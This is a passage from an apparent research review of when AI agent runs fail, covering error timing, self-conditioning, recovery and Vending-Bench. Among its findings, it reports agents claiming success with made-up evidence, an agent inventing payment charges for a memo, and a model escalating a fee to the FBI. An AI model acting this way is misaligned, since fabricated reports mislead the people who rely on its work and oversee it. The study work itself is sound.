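The risk of failure within a single task could still fall, rise or stay constant. But mixed difficulty and noisy timings might by themselves produce a k of about 0.6, and the lower k for humans could partly reflect the mix of people.

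### No clock inside the run

METR's analysis records each attempt only as a pass or a fail. The fits estimate the "hazard at minute 90" by comparing success on tasks of slightly different lengths, without examining what an agent was doing when it failed. Human minutes also don't translate into agent steps, because an agent may write a program in one action that would take a person an hour, then need twenty actions for a repair that would take a person five minutes.

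To infer how the risk of failure changes during a run from success rates on tasks of different lengths, we have to assume that a four-hour task is a two-hour task with two more hours of similar work added. This assumption can be wrong, as in Ruiqi Zhao's arithmetic chains, where the same steps went wrong more often when they were part of a longer chain. A lower success rate on four-hour tasks could come from extra mistakes in the first ten minutes, for instance because the instructions are more complicated.

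The same limit applies to progress between models. Suppose an agent completes the first half of a task 70% of the time, and completes the second half in 70% of those cases, so its overall success rate is 49%. A newer model succeeds 70% of the time. It may have improved to about 84% on both halves, to 100% on only the first half, or to 100% on only the second. If these three possible models also had matching overall success rates at every other task length, their success curves would be identical, with the same k and the same λ.

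## At what point do failed runs go wrong?

Finding where an agent went wrong requires reading the run, because success rates don't show it. In 2026 several teams did this, using human annotators, language models or both. Most found that failures start early, but how early depends on the kind of work and on the rule for choosing which error to count.

### Early errors in terminal work

Zhao and colleagues recorded when errors occurred in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that an agent passes only if the machine ends up in the right state. Seven models attempted the tasks in each of three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people from a team of four then read each failed run in full and decided every label.

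Half of the failed runs contained their decisive error by step 7. The median lock-in came at about step 12, and in runs that had a visible sign, the first one came at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the typical decisive error came about a quarter of the way through. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on the timing (a weighted score of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but they worked from the same draft, which probably made their answers more similar.

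Of the 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 broke off or never finished. Zhao and colleagues excluded these and acknowledge that this may bias the results. Some of the excluded runs timed out, and nobody knows when those went wrong.

The models are also old. They include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and they passed between 19% and 45% of their runs, depending on the model and harness. Rahman and colleagues report a success rate of 82% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents that make fewer errors get further before the first one, so their failures should come later even if nothing else has changed.

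A high but constant risk at every step would be enough to produce failures this early, so the early median doesn't show that the first steps are the riskiest. The average decisive error came at step 12. With constant risk, that average would give a median of 8, and the observed median was 7. Of the 1,794 runs in the full set, successes included, about 590 had a decisive error in the first seven steps, and about half of the roughly 1,200 others had one later. These comparisons are rough because they pool tasks of different length and difficulty.

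Some errors do happen mostly at the start of a run. The most common cause of a decisive error, at 31%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the machine. The silent `cd` command is one example. An agent makes many of its assumptions about a machine when it first starts using it, so we would expect these errors to cluster early. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that faults involving tools and the environment, such as a missing installation, made up 14% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and about 3% in the last third.

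The timing is also nearly the same in their terminal runs, where the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median run length was 24 steps. The two results are only partly independent, because both teams took terminal runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, which supplied 71% of the runs Zhao and colleagues used.

### Later mistakes in software engineering

Rahman and colleagues assembled TRAVERSE, a corpus of 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 are terminal tasks, 565 are repairs to real software projects and 102 are analyses of biological data. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (an agreement score of 0.77) and on which step the first mistake was in (0.73).

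The table gives medians for the 1,423 runs that the team selected as a benchmark.

| Kind of task | First mistake | Length of runs with a mistake | Length of runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | step 14 | 23 steps | 33.5 steps |
| Terminal work | step 7 | 24 steps | 26 steps |
| Biological data analysis | step 2.5 | 9.5 steps | 5 steps |

First mistakes occurred at many different points in both software engineering and terminal work, but in software engineering the typical one came after the middle of the run. The averages show a similar pattern, with the first mistake at step 18 of 28. If every step were equally risky and mistakes didn't affect the length of a run, the average first mistake would come no later than about step 14.

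The labelling rule probably explains part of this. A software agent usually begins by reading the project's code, which the rule doesn't count as a mistake, so it has few chances to make one until it settles on a diagnosis or starts to edit. Mistakes may also have shortened the runs. Software runs with a mistake were about ten steps shorter than those without, perhaps because some agents made a wrong edit and submitted it soon afterwards. Step 14 would be only 42% of the way through a run without a mistake.

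These figures also measure when agents made mistakes, not when runs failed, since agents still solved the task in most of the software runs with a marked mistake.

In *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), which covers only failures, two annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in 102 software runs averaging 52 steps. They agreed on the step about as well as the TRAVERSE annotators had (0.78). In 42 runs the agent made the error while looking for the code to change, in 43 while writing the change, and in 11 while checking it. In the other six, the error was a problem with tools or commands, which can happen at any stage. So the agent went wrong while writing or checking its change in slightly more than half of the runs. Here too, the rule tends to place the error somewhat later, because a wrong idea, such as a mistaken explanation for a bug, counted as an error only once the agent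 had settled on it.

### Fresh faults near the end

Agents also make new mistakes late in a run. Among the wrong steps that Rahman and colleagues sorted, the share that were new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. But the total number of wrong steps rose, so the number of new mistakes did not necessarily fall. If the last third had one and a half times as many wrong steps as the first, both would contain about the same number of new mistakes.

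Problems with stopping and with checking the work appeared almost only in the last third of a run, since they can hardly happen earlier. Agents stopped before the work was done, submitted incomplete results or misjudged whether a test had passed. Stopping problems made up about 6% of mistakes in that third, and checking problems about 4%. These shares are small, but an agent that gets everything else right still has to check its work and decide when to stop.

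### Can anyone tell halfway through?

If most runs go wrong early, it might be possible to tell halfway through which ones will fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters*, using research tasks in which an agent searches the web to answer difficult questions. Five open-weight models reported their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The team also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

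Each signal's score is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run looks better on that signal than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. No signal averaged more than 0.60 halfway through the run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. At the last step, the AUROC for the models' stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining the signals didn't improve early prediction.

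Li and colleagues think this is because research agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, one of their three sets of questions, 87% of runs explicitly changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won Nobel Prizes, and its confidence sank from 70% to 55%. Those doubts were about searches that it later abandoned. At the fourth step it combined the clues and found Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and it finished with 95% confidence.

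The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation, although those later steps are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence predicts success better anyway.

Outcomes were easier to predict in terminal work. Halfway through runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the stated confidence of three models scored 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78 at predicting the outcome. A command can change or delete files, so a bad early step limits what the agent can do later, whereas an unhelpful web search mostly wastes time. Agents also changed direction much less often in terminal work than on BrowseComp. The outcome of research runs may therefore remain undecided for longer, and some agents may fail only when they accept a wrong answer near the end.

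A run can be lost before the failure is visible. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening part of a run and asked whether failure was already locked in. Across 2,659 openings from 600 runs, its "yes" answers were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 29% of the locked-in cases, even when it was given the task's requirements.

The weak signals in research tasks could have the same cause. Halfway through, the models were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. In some runs, the model may already have dismissed the right answer or misread a page without noticing. Li and colleagues measured when failure becomes predictable, which isn't necessarily when it begins. To separate the two, someone could restart the same run many times from its midpoint. If nearly all the restarts failed, the run was probably beyond recovery by then, however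 confident the agent was.

### Longer tasks can still fail early

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) added subtasks to short tasks that agents could solve, to see what happens as tasks get longer. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Their benchmark, HORIZON, contains more than 3,100 runs, mainly by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

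Success fell sharply in all four areas as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, the GPT models succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% at longer lengths. If the second length had meant doing two of the shortest tasks, and errors were independent, success should have been about 86%. So the longer tasks probably had harder parts as well as more of them.

The team concludes that planning and memory errors become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer, but their full results break failures down by area and by model, not by length. Planning errors accounted for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude Sonnet 4's, while limited memory accounted for 18% and 2%, respectively. A language model assigned these causes. It agreed well with a human annotator on 40 test runs (0.84), although two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

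Even if planning errors become more common in longer tasks, they needn't happen late. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that planning errors often arise early and spread. In one database task, the agent had to report several statistics about the high schools in Amador County, including enrollment, test scores and the largest school. The request had too many parts for the agent, and it went wrong as soon as it tried to answer, writing a single query that counted the high-poverty schools. In the robot tasks, the model writes the entire plan before the arm moves, so every planning error comes before the first action, however long the task is.

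### Early compared with what?

A failed run often continues long after its decisive error, which makes the error look early as a fraction of the run. In the terminal runs, Zhao and colleagues found a median of only one step between the decisive error and lock-in. The median positions of the two, steps 7 and 12, are further apart because some runs stayed repairable for a long time, 239 of them for more than ten steps. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. If the harness had stopped every run at lock-in, the decisive error would have been the last step in 39% of them, and the last or second to last in at least half. The agents would have made the same mistakes at the same step numbers, but most of the errors would look late as a fraction of the run.

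One way around the problem is to divide the step number of the mistake by the length of a run that went well. This changes little in the TRAVERSE terminal runs. Runs without a mistake had a median length of 26 steps, so a mistake at step 7 still comes about a quarter of the way through. The long endings of failed runs therefore don't fully explain why mistakes in terminal work appear early. The comparison isn't exact, because runs without mistakes may come from easier tasks and some of them failed anyway. It would be better to use the length of successful runs on the same task.

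### Choosing the earliest cause

Wang, Wen and colleagues, who studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, report the earliest starting point for failures. In the 88 runs for which they could calculate a position, the median failure began 18% of the way through. In one system, whose typical run lasted nine steps, that point would be the second step.

Claude annotated the runs and had to find the earliest fault that led to each failure. This rule favours early dates because a long run usually has several weak points, and an annotator who knows how the run ended can often connect the ending to one of the first. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also led to the failure. Correcting the first fault might not have saved those runs, but under this rule the failure is still dated to it.

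Teams of agents can also fail at the start in ways that a single agent can't. In 20% of one system's runs, a managing agent passed a garbled or wrong version of the task to the agents meant to solve it. Wang, Wen and colleagues also dropped seven runs that were too long to read in one pass. For these reasons, the figure of 0.18 is weak evidence about a single agent working for hundreds of steps.

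TRAVERSE limits hindsight by judging each step on what the agent knew at the time. Zhao and colleagues used hindsight to look for the error that determined the outcome, which need not be the first error. Both placed the failure at step 7 in terminal tasks, so hindsight probably isn't the main reason it appears so early there, although other differences between the two methods could have offset the effect of hindsight.

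Wang, Xie and Huo also tested some of their labels. They picked 30 of their 102 failed software runs at random, replaced the step they had marked as the decisive error with a corrected one, and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded. This is much stronger evidence than a label alone, because the agent had to do the rest of the work itself. The test doesn't rule out that a later correction would also have worked, or that some runs would have succeeded after a restart without any correction, since agents vary from one attempt to the next.

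After removing unclear tasks and unfair tests, the same team had 364 failed runs. They kept only the 102 with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests can point to several separate errors. So for more than two thirds of the usable failures, the team did not determine when the run went wrong.

Rahman and colleagues had a similar problem because 43% of failed runs overall had no single turning point. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in terminal work and 28% in biology. The figures for first mistakes exclude these runs. When an agent drifts off course through a series of poor but defensible choices, no single step marks the failure, and it may become certain only late in the run. Studies that locate a single error cover only the failures that have one, so they may make failure look earlier and more sudden than it usually is.

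### Dates from language models

People can't read every run, so researchers increasingly ask language models to find the error. The models aren't yet good at it. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on runs that human annotators had labelled. The best model for each kind of task found the exact first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best scores to 49% and 54%.

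Wang, Xie and Huo did better with a system that hides irrelevant tool output, starts from the failed test and lets the model look up hidden details when it needs them. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system found the exact step where the run went wrong in 52% of their software runs and came within three steps in 66%. When they also gave it a correct solution to the task, it found the exact step slightly less often, in 49% of runs. They suggest that the solution drew the model's attention to the code changes and away from earlier planning errors. That would make the system place the error too late, but the difference is only three runs.

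Whether a model picks a step that is too early or too late also depends on what it is asked to find. A model looking for the cause of a failure may stop at a late symptom. But when Claude looked for the earliest fault and disagreed with the human annotators, it usually chose an earlier step than they did.

These misses are large for studies of timing. In terminal runs, the median first mistake came at step 7, and even the smallest average miss, by GPT-5.5, was 6.7 steps.

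## What happens after the first mistake?

In the TRAVERSE runs, agents were much more likely to take a wrong step right after another wrong step. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues calculated these rates from human labels for each step, without using a language model as judge.

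Streaks of wrong steps are short, averaging 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in terminal work if the chance of another wrong step stays the same throughout a streak. But the end of a streak doesn't mean that the agent has fixed anything. In 84% of the failed runs in these two areas, the last step was labeled "correct", because an agent can take sensible steps in a run that is already lost.

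### Why wrong steps cluster

These rates alone don't show that one error causes the next, because hard tasks also produce clusters of errors. Suppose an agent's mistakes have no effect on its later steps. It gets 2% of steps wrong in 95% of its runs, and 60% wrong in the other 5%, where the task is beyond its ability. Across all runs, it would get the next step wrong 3.2% of the time after a correct step and 38% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to the pattern in software engineering.

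The same doubt applies to an older figure that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite. When GPT-4 edited files in the SWE-agent harness, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but after one failed edit only 57.2% did. The failure may have made the model worse at editing, or the edits that failed may have been harder to begin with.

An agent's errors can also damage the environment it works in. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix several bugs in the same software project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each fix started from a correct copy of the project, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The earlier mistakes clearly caused some of the later failures, but they may have done so only through the broken code, without making the model reason worse.

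A third possibility is that the model's own mistakes influence it because they remain in its context window. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can separate these explanations by reading finished runs. They propose saving the state of a run partway through, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting the agent continue. If it then behaves differently, the changed history must be the reason.

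Such tests need care, because a restored run may not match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool would fail.

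### An experiment with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind on a task with no outside environment to damage. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the value, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and instructions the model needs, so it can fail only by carrying out the instructions incorrectly.

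All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the scoring doesn't penalize a model for starting a turn from a wrong total. If the previous total is 40 when it should be 45, and the next word is worth 7, then 47 counts as correct.

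By turn 100, the conversation is much longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when every answer in the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even though the conversation was the same length. This further drop is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

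Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But they still showed self-conditioning, getting worse as the share of errors in their history rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models learn. They train mostly by predicting how a text continues, and larger models are better at picking up patterns from the text in front of them. This helps when the text contains good examples, but a series of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

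### Why thinking models were different

The Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning in thinking mode, where they reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' developers had trained this mode with reinforcement learning.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for this protection. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, so it may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which may let the model approach each new turn independently. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers.

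If reinforcement learning itself removes self-conditioning, it should help most late in a run, when more mistakes have built up. If the protection instead comes from removing old reasoning, a change to the harness might reduce late errors as much as training does.

The experiment doesn't show whether the thinking models avoided self-conditioning because of their training or because their old reasoning was removed from the conversation. The same Qwen3 models did self-condition with thinking switched off, so training alone didn't prevent it. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still got worse as errors built up, so reasoning alone wasn't enough either. But the Gemma3 models had to see their earlier reasoning, since they stopped reasoning without it. They therefore differed from the thinking models in both their training and their history. A better test would leave the thinking models'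 old reasoning in the conversation and see whether self-conditioning came back.

Gemma3 12B, which doesn't reason before answering, did stay accurate for longer when it was given only the most recent turns, and it did better with fewer turns. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total from the history. An agent repairing a program also has to remember what it has already changed and why.

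Asking models to check themselves worked less well. The prompt told them to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new word. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Thinking helps models recover more on some kinds of problems than on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary ones on single questions rather than agent tasks. On problems that reward step-by-step work, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often.

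### Do agents repeat themselves in realistic tasks?

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning outside the running-sum task by reading failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They estimate that the agent repeated or built on its earlier mistakes in 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

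These figures come from reading the annotations, so they have the same weakness as the TRAVERSE rates. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Its earlier searches may have led it to search the same way again, or it may have had no better idea from the start.

Later experiments give stronger evidence that a model's own past output affects what it does next. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested what six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) did after a tool call failed. Having the failed call and its error message in the conversation made the models more likely to repeat the call. When they had four possible calls to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

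To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The probability of repeating the call still rose, and 83% of the effect came from the text of the call being there to copy. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The result fits the idea that models continue patterns in their context, but much larger models may handle a failed call better.

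Models also seem less likely to correct their own wrong claims than those from other sources. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process 400 records one at a time and number each of its answers. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps). Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 at the end of the test window, up to 20 steps later. A reminder of the correct count before each record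 corrected the count within one or two steps.

Under the scoring rule for the running sum, all of those later counts would be correct, because the model properly added 1 to the previous number each time. But someone checking the actual count would mark them all wrong. A long series of wrong steps can therefore contain only one real mistake, and doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less accurate.

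### Does a fresh start help?

If past errors cause later ones, clearing them from the context before trying again should help. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) estimates that a failed attempt left in the context makes each step of the next attempt 7.1 times as likely to go wrong. The estimate comes from one company's published results for its coding agent, which solved 76.1% of tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three. If the tries had been independent, three of them should have solved 98.6%.

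But some tasks are too hard for an agent, however often it tries. Yang shows this with another coding agent, which started afresh each time. It solved 33.2% of tasks in one try. If its tries were independent, it should have solved 86.7% in five, but it solved only 49.5%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in difficulty between tasks. The same differences could account for much of the first agent's shortfall, so the factor of 7.1 is probably too high.

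In direct tests, fresh starts have not improved task success. In Gumaan's experiments, deleting the failed call and trying again was the worst of the remedies for repetition, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats and no change in task success. Deleting the failure recreated the context that had led to it, so the model tended to make the same call. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compared 20 attempts at agent tasks that used a fresh context with 20 ordinary attempts. The fresh-context runs failed in different ways but succeeded no more often, though a test this small could have missed a modest benefit.

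### How often do agents recover?

In TRAVERSE, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in terminal work, so the overall figure mainly reflects the large number of terminal runs in the collection.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In 76% of the software runs with a mistake, the agent did not catch it through its own reasoning. But software projects come with tests, and a failing test shows the agent that something is wrong, while a passing one confirms the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. Agents in both settings seldom found a mistake when nothing was visibly broken, catching it in only about one run in seven.

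This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the software and terminal runs also differ in their tasks and in the models that attempted them. A high recovery rate could also be partly due to mistakes that were easy to offset. Rahman and colleagues call the contrast between areas "directional" because it rests on smaller samples than their main results.

Zhao and colleagues found a repaired error in 71% of successful terminal runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with TRAVERSE's 19%, which is a share of runs with a mistake. If 71% of the 610 successful runs had an error, then about 433 runs succeeded despite one, while 1,184 runs failed, each with a decisive error. So only about 27% of the runs with errors succeeded, which is fairly close to TRAVERSE's figure.

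Recovery looks even rarer when a judge checks whether the agent corrected each error. *ReflectPO* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge runs by the small model Qwen3-8B on two sets of tool-use tasks. Qwen3-8B later corrected 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that had any.

### How long does a mistake stay repairable?

In the failed terminal runs, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, but the gap was at least three steps in 44% of the runs. A better agent might still have repaired some of these mistakes later.

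Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. A limit may save computation, but the difference doesn't show that shorter attempts work better. A successful repair ends as soon as the problem is fixed, whereas a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or runs out of steps. Easy problems also take less time to fix.

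Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent responds to an error than on whether the error is visible.

The gap probably exaggerates this. For failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses that came before lock-in, and visible signs tended to come after it. Some agents did ignore useful signs, but in many failed runs the first one came too late for any response to count.

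Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested more directly how delay affects recovery. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks, most of which involved several applications. Annotators found the mistake that ruined each run and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The team restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the mistake and let the same model continue while able to see its own history. The table shows how often the task was then completed by the three models that had done best on the original tasks.

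| Steps since the mistake | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 29% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 15 | 14% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 0% | 18% | 6% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps they could no longer see the one that showed the mistake. Hu, Li and colleagues conclude that recovery collapses once that screenshot is gone. The decline up to that point is fairly steady, but the zeros in the last row are weak evidence of a collapse, because the published percentages imply that these three models had only about 20 runs between them at 25 steps. The other three models had many more runs, but they rarely recovered even right after a mistake.

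The runs at 25 steps also come only from attempts that continued that long after the mistake, so they may contain different kinds of mistakes from the runs at 0 steps. Every starting point comes from a run that the same model had already failed, so the rates are likely to be lower than for mistakes in general, and comparing them directly with the TRAVERSE figures would be misleading.

Finding the mistake was much of the difficulty. Without help, the models detected a problem in at most 38% of the restored runs. Hu, Li and colleagues restarted each run from the same point with a warning that an earlier step had gone wrong, and again with the location and type of the mistake. The warning alone improved results about a third as much as the full information did. Even when told where the mistake was, the models often couldn't repair it.

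In one task, an agent had to check a user's subscriptions in a banking application, write a memo about them and prepare a post for a professional network. At step 14, it skipped seven real payment records and invented the charges instead. The invented figures went into the saved memo and, 50 steps later, into the draft post. Correcting the post would have left the memo wrong, and the agent could get the true figures only by going back to the banking application. In 67% of restored runs where the mistake was in a different application from the one on screen, agents without hints never returned to the application where the mistake had started.

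This kind of failure can happen without self-conditioning. The invented charges remain in the memo even if the model reasons perfectly from then on. Thinking may stop a model from copying its past errors, but it doesn't undo the effects they have already had.

### What failed runs do with their remaining steps

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed terminal runs by what the agent spent most of its steps on after lock-in.

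| What the agent mostly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to fix the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

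Agents that detected a problem but misidentified its cause used up the most steps. Each repair could look reasonable even though it addressed the wrong problem.

Made-up evidence is another late error that usually has an earlier cause. It appeared in 26% of failed runs, including some where the agent spent most of its time on something else. In 84% of cases, it began at or after lock-in. Training an agent to report honestly would remove this misconduct, which would be valuable in itself, but would usually leave the task unfinished.

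### How early mistakes create late ones

Because so many late errors follow from earlier ones, avoiding or repairing an early mistake can prevent several later ones. If each wrong step in a streak causes the next, the TRAVERSE rates imply that preventing the first one in terminal work also removes roughly 1.4 later ones on average. Some streaks occur because the task is hard, which would make the true effect smaller. But this estimate counts only unbroken streaks, so it misses mistakes like the invented charges, which can do their damage dozens of steps later.

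Next-step effects also make the error rate rise early in a run, but it soon levels off. Suppose an agent starts a terminal task with a 5.3% chance of error, and its chance of error at each later step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, at the TRAVERSE rates. Its error rate passes 10% by the fourth step and levels off at about 11%. If the error rate keeps rising over dozens of steps, something else must be contributing, such as mistakes accumulating in the context, lasting damage to the environment, or harder work near the end.

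Because an early mistake can cause later ones, it is harder to compare a model before and after training. Suppose training only teaches an agent to confirm which folder it is in before it starts. The agent will then write fewer files in the wrong place at steps 10 to 20, so its error rate there will fall. Training would seem to have improved the middle of the run, although the agent had learned nothing new about that part of the work.

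Comparing only runs that are still free of errors avoids this problem, but it leaves out any improvement in recovery. Starting both models from the same state, just after a mistake, would measure that improvement. But if the old model wrote the history they both continue from, the trained model is dealing with another model's mistakes, which it may notice more easily than its own.

When training reduces early mistakes, more runs reach the late steps without a mistake. The total number of late errors can then fall while the number of runs whose first mistake comes late rises.

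## Do agents fail because they run out of context or steps?

A context window holds a limited amount of text, and most harnesses stop a run after a set number of steps or minutes. Context and run length could cause failures in three ways. The model may become less accurate as its context grows, well before the window is full. The harness may cut a run off while the agent is still working. Or the agent may change its behavior as a limit approaches, for instance by skipping checks to finish. All three would tend to produce failures late in a run, but a larger step budget would not help a model that loses accuracy in long contexts.

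### Breakdowns in Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, orders goods from suppliers by email, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it can save notes.

All nine models had runs that derailed, usually after the agent misread a delivery date. The agent assumed the goods had arrived on the morning of the expected day, tried to stock them, and got an error. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have waited a few hours but instead declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime.

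Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full context window caused the breakdowns by comparing the day sales stopped with the day the window filled, averaged over five runs per model.

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
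| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation was only 0.17, and the paper concluded that growing context can't be the whole explanation. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that growing context is the whole explanation, because a model that uses few messages per day will reach both points on a later day.

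Their other evidence is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled and the amount of text stopped growing. GPT-4o mini still declined with a window of 10,000 tokens, but it did worse with larger windows, which suggests that extra text does some harm. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the window filled and old messages began to drop out, so forgetting could also have contributed. In a later interview on the podcast Latent Space, Backlund and Petersson themselves discussed why long context windows can lead agents into "meltdown loops".

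The best current models no longer break down like this. Andon Labs' page for the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate for a simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens. The harness keeps only about 69,000 tokens in context at a time, according to *Vending-Bench* (2026), a reference page on the benchmark, so the context window must be full for nearly the entire year. The new version also has better tools for notes and reminders, which may account for some of the stability.

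The models now differ mostly in how well they do business. GPT-6 Astra finishes the year with $15,515 on average, and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how the model placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and suspected that its suppliers were part of a test. Even the best of these results is far below the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

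### More text or more steps?

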